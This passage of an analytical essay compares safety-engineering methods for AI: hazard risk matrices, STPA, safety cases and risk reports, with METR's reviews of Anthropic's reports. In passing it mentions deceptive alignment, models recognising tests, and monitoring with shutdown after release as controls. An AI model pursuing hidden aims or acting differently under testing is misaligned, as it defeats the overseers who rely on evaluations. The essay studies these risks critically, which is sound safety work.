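The stated reason no longer applies to the best coding models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the latest measurements by METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic's incidents. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original chart. In the November update, METR added much longer tasks and found that some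 capabilities were still improving exponentially. A few years of growth at that rate would take models far beyond the single function or module that suited Codex, although a long task may still come with a precise specification.

The models are weaker where success is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Designing a weapons system from a statement of intent takes that kind of judgement, along with parts and physical testing that coding tests don't cover. METR's figures undermine the reason for the E, but they don't show which letter should replace it.

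### Ranking hazards or mapping control

The paper cites Leveson's work twice, and like STPA it defines losses that stakeholders care about. But it draws no control structure and lists no unsafe control actions. It also refers to a hazard "becoming reality", so its hazards are closer to possible events than to the system states that Leveson and Thomas mean by the term.

Leveson had already criticised this style of ranking in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019). She argues that nobody can accurately predict likelihood for a new system, because the record of older systems provides little information about it. Catastrophic events that look rare then get less attention than they deserve. The official assessors of the Black Hawk, a US military helicopter, rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, the same 1E rating as the Codex weapons hazard.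 An STPA team found realistic, relatively likely ways that each of the failures dismissed as improbable could happen. The official assessors had considered only backup hardware and careful software development, neither of which corrects a flawed requirement.

She also describes a naval vessel that went into service based on its official assessment, while its operators ignored an STPA. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine, and the accident sounded like one of the STPA scenarios. Leveson calls such evidence anecdotal, and it comes from projects where her own group applied STPA. She knew of no scientific test of the risk matrix's accuracy.

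OpenAI's team had good reasons to rank hazards anyway. Users of the API could build almost anything with it, so the team could not draw one diagram of the people and software involved. Rismani and colleagues could analyse an image generator only after narrowing the analysis to one filmmaker and one video. Ranking also lets a team compare a bug with a weapon and decide where to spend its time, which was not possible with the unranked list from Carlucci and colleagues. The Codex team also wrote its reason next to the rating, so later readers can see when that reason no longer applies.

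The sample table has a column for controls but none for who must carry them out. Code-checking tools can catch a dangerous bug only if someone runs them, and that could be OpenAI, a company building on the API or the individual programmer. In STPA terms, the programmer is a controller who accepts or rejects each suggestion, and whose process model is wrong when bad code looks correct. The team found this danger and proposed sensible remedies without a diagram of the control structure, but drawing one would have made them specify who was responsible for each remedy.

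In her 2019 article, Leveson proposes a compromise that keeps the matrix but rates hazards instead of component failures, as the Codex team did, and judges likelihood by the strength of the possible controls. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis that she supervised, builds a new matrix on a similar idea. Judged this way, the weapons hazard would probably have scored worse, because in 2022 it was limited mainly by the model's lack of skill, which is not a control. Improving the model removes that protection.

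### Khlaaf's revision

Khlaaf (2023), by then at the security company Trail of Bits, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the hazard sources in the 2022 Codex analysis are too general to help analysts find hazards systematically. She proposes using an operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars that describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. For example, a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets in snow.

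For AI, she proposes five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could enter, legally protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at stake. Analysts look for hazards in each combination of these. In her worked example, which she rates 2B, a skin cancer classifier misses a cancer in a patient with darker skin because its training data left out such patients. A hospital could test this claim before using the classifier, unlike a vague claim such as "Codex produces bias."

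This approach requires a separate assessment for every intended use, and she lists 17 application domains before any subdivision. A company selling a general-purpose model may not know most of its uses. She sees this as a reason to stop trying to assess such models in general, much as aviation regulators do not certify a generic aircraft.

In the 2023 paper, Khlaaf recommends building on MIL-STD-882E and keeps the Hazard Risk Index rather than replacing the ranking with STPA. She says analysts also need STPA and safety cases to study how parts of a system interact. She says estimating likelihood is outside the paper's scope, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The paper therefore gives no method for the likelihood half of the index.

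Her view of alignment changed more sharply. In 2022 alignment was one of the six hazard sources. In 2023 she argued that doing what people intend is a system requirement, while safety concerns the harm a system can do even when it meets its requirements. The Mars lander's software would be an example of such a system.

### What OpenAI did next, and who should set the limit

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most dangerous capabilities, in December 2023. In it, OpenAI planned to rate each risk before and after mitigation, which resembles the Codex table. The resemblance may mean little, since safety engineers commonly rate risks both ways. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits frameworks by Anthropic and Meta for some of its ideas. Its sections on choosing and grading risks do not mention the Codex paper or use a Hazard Risk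 Index, so it is unclear from them whether OpenAI kept any of the 2022 method.

The revised framework sets capability thresholds for models. A model that reaches "High" capability in a tracked area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company still considers likelihood when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, but the framework covers only hazards that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

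This reverses the ranking in the 2022 sample. Biased code and ordinary bugs, which the team rated unacceptable before controls, mostly fall below the new threshold. OpenAI says that other parts of its safety work cover lesser harms. Help with weapons, the only one of the three rated acceptable before controls, is the closest to what the framework now tracks. Capability tests, which previously informed a probability estimate, now trigger the decision.

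Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that broad capability evaluations are displacing real safety assessment. Their paper, written at the AI Now Institute, is mainly about military uses. They cite the Codex paper as an example of how systematic safety thinking can make capability evaluations constructive, but say that these evaluations do not identify hazards in a particular context of use.

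Their larger complaint is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. They follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk and who held that, in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and leave the limit to society. Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, near the level of risk people already accept in daily life. Khlaaf and West do not apply this argument to Khlaaf's earlier Codex table, but it plainly applies. The table is not based on any such public limit, and under it, the upper management of the company selling the product can accept a 2C risk on behalf of everyone else.

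They are right that a developer has an interest in where the threshold is set. But they give no figure for AI and accept that agreeing on one could take years or decades. Companies will keep releasing models in the meantime. Publishing a rating with the reason for it does not settle who should decide, but it gives outsiders a specific judgement to challenge.

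## Do safety cases carry over to frontier models?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It sets out the whole line of reasoning, whereas the Codex team gave its reason for an "improbable" rating in a sentence or two. Engineers have long written safety cases for reactors, oil platforms and aircraft, and since 2024 AI researchers have proposed them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available.

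### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Disasters shaped the idea, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), by Richard Hawkins of the University of York, lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. After Piper Alpha, a public inquiry led Britain to require safety cases offshore, alongside fixed rules. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms in the 1990s, explains in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the operator decides what to argue and the regulator scrutinises the result. He thinks rules alone could not have kept up with the technology.

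A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot plan an attack on a power grid, and offers as evidence that the model failed 50 hacking tasks. The developer must also explain why a model that fails these tasks would fail at the real attack. It might argue that the tasks were easier than a real attack and that the testers did all they could to help the model pass. Without such an argument, a reader can't tell whether the tests were relevant.

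Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a tree with the main claim at the top, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, describes how researchers at York developed it. They first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument directly, but found that industry needed to show its reasoning at several levels of detail. They therefore combined his ideas with methods for breaking engineering goals into smaller ones. The tree also needs a list of hazards to cover, which STPA can supply. *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, by Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, pairs the two methods.

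No safety case guarantees zero risk. British regulators expect the owner of a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle the Codex team also borrowed. The owner must keep adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. For example, an oil company would have to fit a cheap valve that halved the chance of a fire, but would not have to rebuild the platform to reduce the risk slightly further.

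Feakins and colleagues think ALARP could help when the severity of a risk seems infinite, as it does if a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity. Any risk score that combines severity with probability then seems infinite too. Under ALARP, a developer could still deploy the model once the cost of further precautions was grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But this doesn't seem to solve the problem, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Someone has to put a finite value on the catastrophe, or set a limit on its probability, before a developer can use ALARP to decide when to stop adding precautions.

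### From safety cases to risk reports

Two papers from 2024 brought safety cases to frontier AI. Joshua Clymer and three colleagues defined a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. They concentrated on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Marie Davidsen Buhl and four colleagues considered a wider range of hazards, including help with making weapons. Both papers cited industries that already use safety cases to justify using them for AI. The UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases the same year. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

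By late 2026 Anthropic was publishing its safety arguments under a name other than "safety cases". It began with a pilot in October 2025, as practice for obligations that its own policy might later impose. In the pilot, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument on misalignment as eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, followed by a list of limitations. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely" in the models covered. Its four subclaims draw on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment assessment. The structure is close to that of a safety case, but the report grades its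 claims with terms such as "somewhat likely", whereas a traditional safety case asserts that the system is acceptably safe.

### What the AI versions leave out

Feakins and colleagues, who work at York, reconstruct the reasoning behind the 2024 proposals in three steps:

- Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
- Those industries offer techniques that developers can translate to frontier AI.
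- Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

The York authors then add that if developers carry over none of the relevant techniques, the middle step becomes irrelevant and the conclusion loses its support. That condition is extreme as worded, and they accept that the AI papers use established notations and cite the older literature. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the AI safety cases leave out the most important part.

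In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. Clymer's framework concentrates on the decision to deploy and on a specific "deployment window". Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not only because it didn't crash in tests. For AI, they want to see developers filter information about weapons out of the training data, for example, or assess the danger of a design that hides a model's reasoning before they build it.

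The complaint fits the 2024 papers better than it fits Anthropic's August report, which appeared after the York paper. That report covers use both inside and outside the company, and one of its subclaims concerns the training process. Still, examining the training afterwards to judge the result is different from using a list of hazards to shape the training. The report's claims are mostly about how likely existing models are to cause harm.

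Feakins and colleagues at York also find a missing step in a published template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. One claim in the template is that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". They object that the template supports this claim with evidence but no argument connecting the two.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) analyses a fuller version of the same branch. Developers cannot test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release. The developer promises to detect any new kind of attack within a day, revise the safety case within five more days and take the model offline within another day. This version has more structure than the York authors allow, but their objection still applies. A promise to switch the model off within a week does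 not support a claim of no risk, because attackers could exploit the model during that week.

Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in GSN. The top goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Below it they place two sample hazards. The first is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and the second is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They divide the argument for each hazard into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and every branch ends in evidence.

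In the same paper's worked example on weapons, developers cannot remove all the relevant information from the training data, so they use human feedback to train the model to behave as people want. This training is imperfect, so they add deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The owner of the risk then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including the side effect that human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

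The sketch draws its evidence from published research on many systems, so it illustrates how a safety case could be structured but does not make one for any real model. It depends on each risk having an owner, but Carlucci and colleagues found that the companies' public documents do not always name one.

### Whether the old methods fit

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the safety-case method Assurance 2.0, doubt that conventional assurance can work on a neural network at all. They argue that it requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with layers of simpler systems that engineers can analyse fully.

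This approach suits machines whose dangerous states are easy to define, such as a car about to hit something, although even there the guard may need machine learning to recognise the obstacle. It is much harder to apply to a language model, because no simple program can determine whether a paragraph about chemistry will help someone study or help them poison someone.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, also think that the classical approach falls short. They reviewed 112 studies and identified several ways AI differs from the systems that safety cases were first used for. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, and some unexpected behaviour appears only in use or in realistic tests. Evaluators often have no right answer to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces.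 Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, but a company that builds on someone else's model cannot keep that model from changing.

In response, Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates, four patterns for recurring problems, and a catalogue of claims, arguments and evidence. They want developers to update the safety case whenever tests or monitoring produce new results. Their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, where human evaluators provide a natural baseline. There is no obvious equivalent baseline for a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon.

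Lee and colleagues and the York authors largely agree that a safety case should change throughout a system's life, but they differ in emphasis. The York authors want more safety decisions made during development, while Lee and colleagues expect much of the important knowledge to come from testing and use. Developers of language models will need to learn a lot from testing and use, because nobody can specify a model's abilities in advance. But they can decide to filter the training data before they know what the model will be able to do.

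### Leveson's objection and the danger of paper safety

Leveson's objection to safety cases would apply even if the methods suited AI perfectly. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe. She worries about confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. An STPA analyst instead starts by looking for ways the system could cause a loss.

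Her main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* recounts that the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that North Sea data do not support this. He is right to ask for a source, but the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime started, so they cannot show that the regime made platforms safer. He also mentions a 2003 literature review of the perceived benefits of safety cases, which found good support for the view that they improved the identification and control of hazards.

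Wilkinson largely agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias. His remedy is a capable regulator that challenges the operator's safety case, and he thinks her paper pays too little attention to this. Hawkins has since proposed a way of building safety cases that is meant to counter confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and paperwork exercises, which are much the same faults Leveson criticizes.

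Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms but concede that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases. This concession weakens the starting point of the 2026 critique, which Habli co-wrote. The York authors write that the case for borrowing rests on other industries having used safety cases successfully. If nobody has shown that success, AI developers who carried the techniques over faithfully would be adopting a respected but unproven method.

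Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a related objection in 2025, arguing that companies should focus on risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", roughly that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt has repeated the engineers' own warning about paper safety.

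That is a good answer to a complaint about bad safety cases. It is less convincing about good ones, because even a diligent team that has to conclude a system is "acceptably safe" has a reason to stop looking for problems once it can reach that conclusion. In a risk report, a team can conclude that the risk is high, though a company with a model to sell may be reluctant to publish that.

### The arithmetic of confidence

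Even a careful safety case leaves readers unsure how likely its main claim is to be true. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to try to calculate this for the seven-day branch of the hacking argument. They assigned seven probabilities: three for how well the evidence supported each promise, three for whether that evidence was trustworthy, and one for whether the three promises together were enough.

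Barrett and colleagues combined the probabilities for the branch's seven parts in two ways. The first method multiplies them, which is correct if the parts are independent. The second adds up the doubt about each part and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a minimum. With made-up probabilities between 60% and 90%, the first method gave the branch about 17% and the second gave zero. To reach 95% for this one branch, each part would need about 99.3% under either method. They expect that to be extremely difficult, and the full safety case has many more parts.

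An example with round numbers, not taken from the study, shows why. Suppose ten claims must all be true, and each is held with 95% confidence. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If nobody knows how they are related, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two claims can be false together, because the ten 5% doubts then add up, and 95% if the same doubt lies behind all ten.

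Real claims are rarely independent. In the hacking argument, the same team and budget might cover detection, revision and shutdown, so one round of staff cuts could weaken all three. Spelling out more assumptions also raises the total doubt, because each assumption adds its own. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but this makes the result more subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems, which rules out most of the frontier AI cases that worry people.

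Several separate lines of evidence can justify more confidence in a claim than any one of them alone, and Anthropic's claim about unknown misalignment appears to rely on this. None of its four subclaims is stronger than "unlikely", but together they support "very unlikely". This inference is reasonable only if the four would not all fail for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment assessment and the reassuring experience with earlier models are both weaker evidence.

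### METR's challenge to Anthropic

Barrett and colleagues recommend giving outsiders the explicit job of finding flaws in a developer's safety case. METR has done something similar with Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

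METR reviewed the August report twice. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

METR's reviewers also saw extensive non-public data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

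Much of the disagreement was about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report described AI as making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been true, but it omitted the uncertainty that a safety case is supposed to state.

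Readers cannot check METR's judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion study, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's concern was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a real concern, and METR was free to give its main conclusions and to describe what was missing. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

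That is still an improvement, since METR did find a weakness that the public report had concealed. But it falls well short of the regulatory scrutiny described in Wilkinson's reply to Leveson. In Britain and Australia, a company that wants to run an offshore platform must produce a safety case and defend it to the regulator. METR published its findings on 5 November, about models that Anthropic already had in mid-July, and had no power to stop the company from using them.
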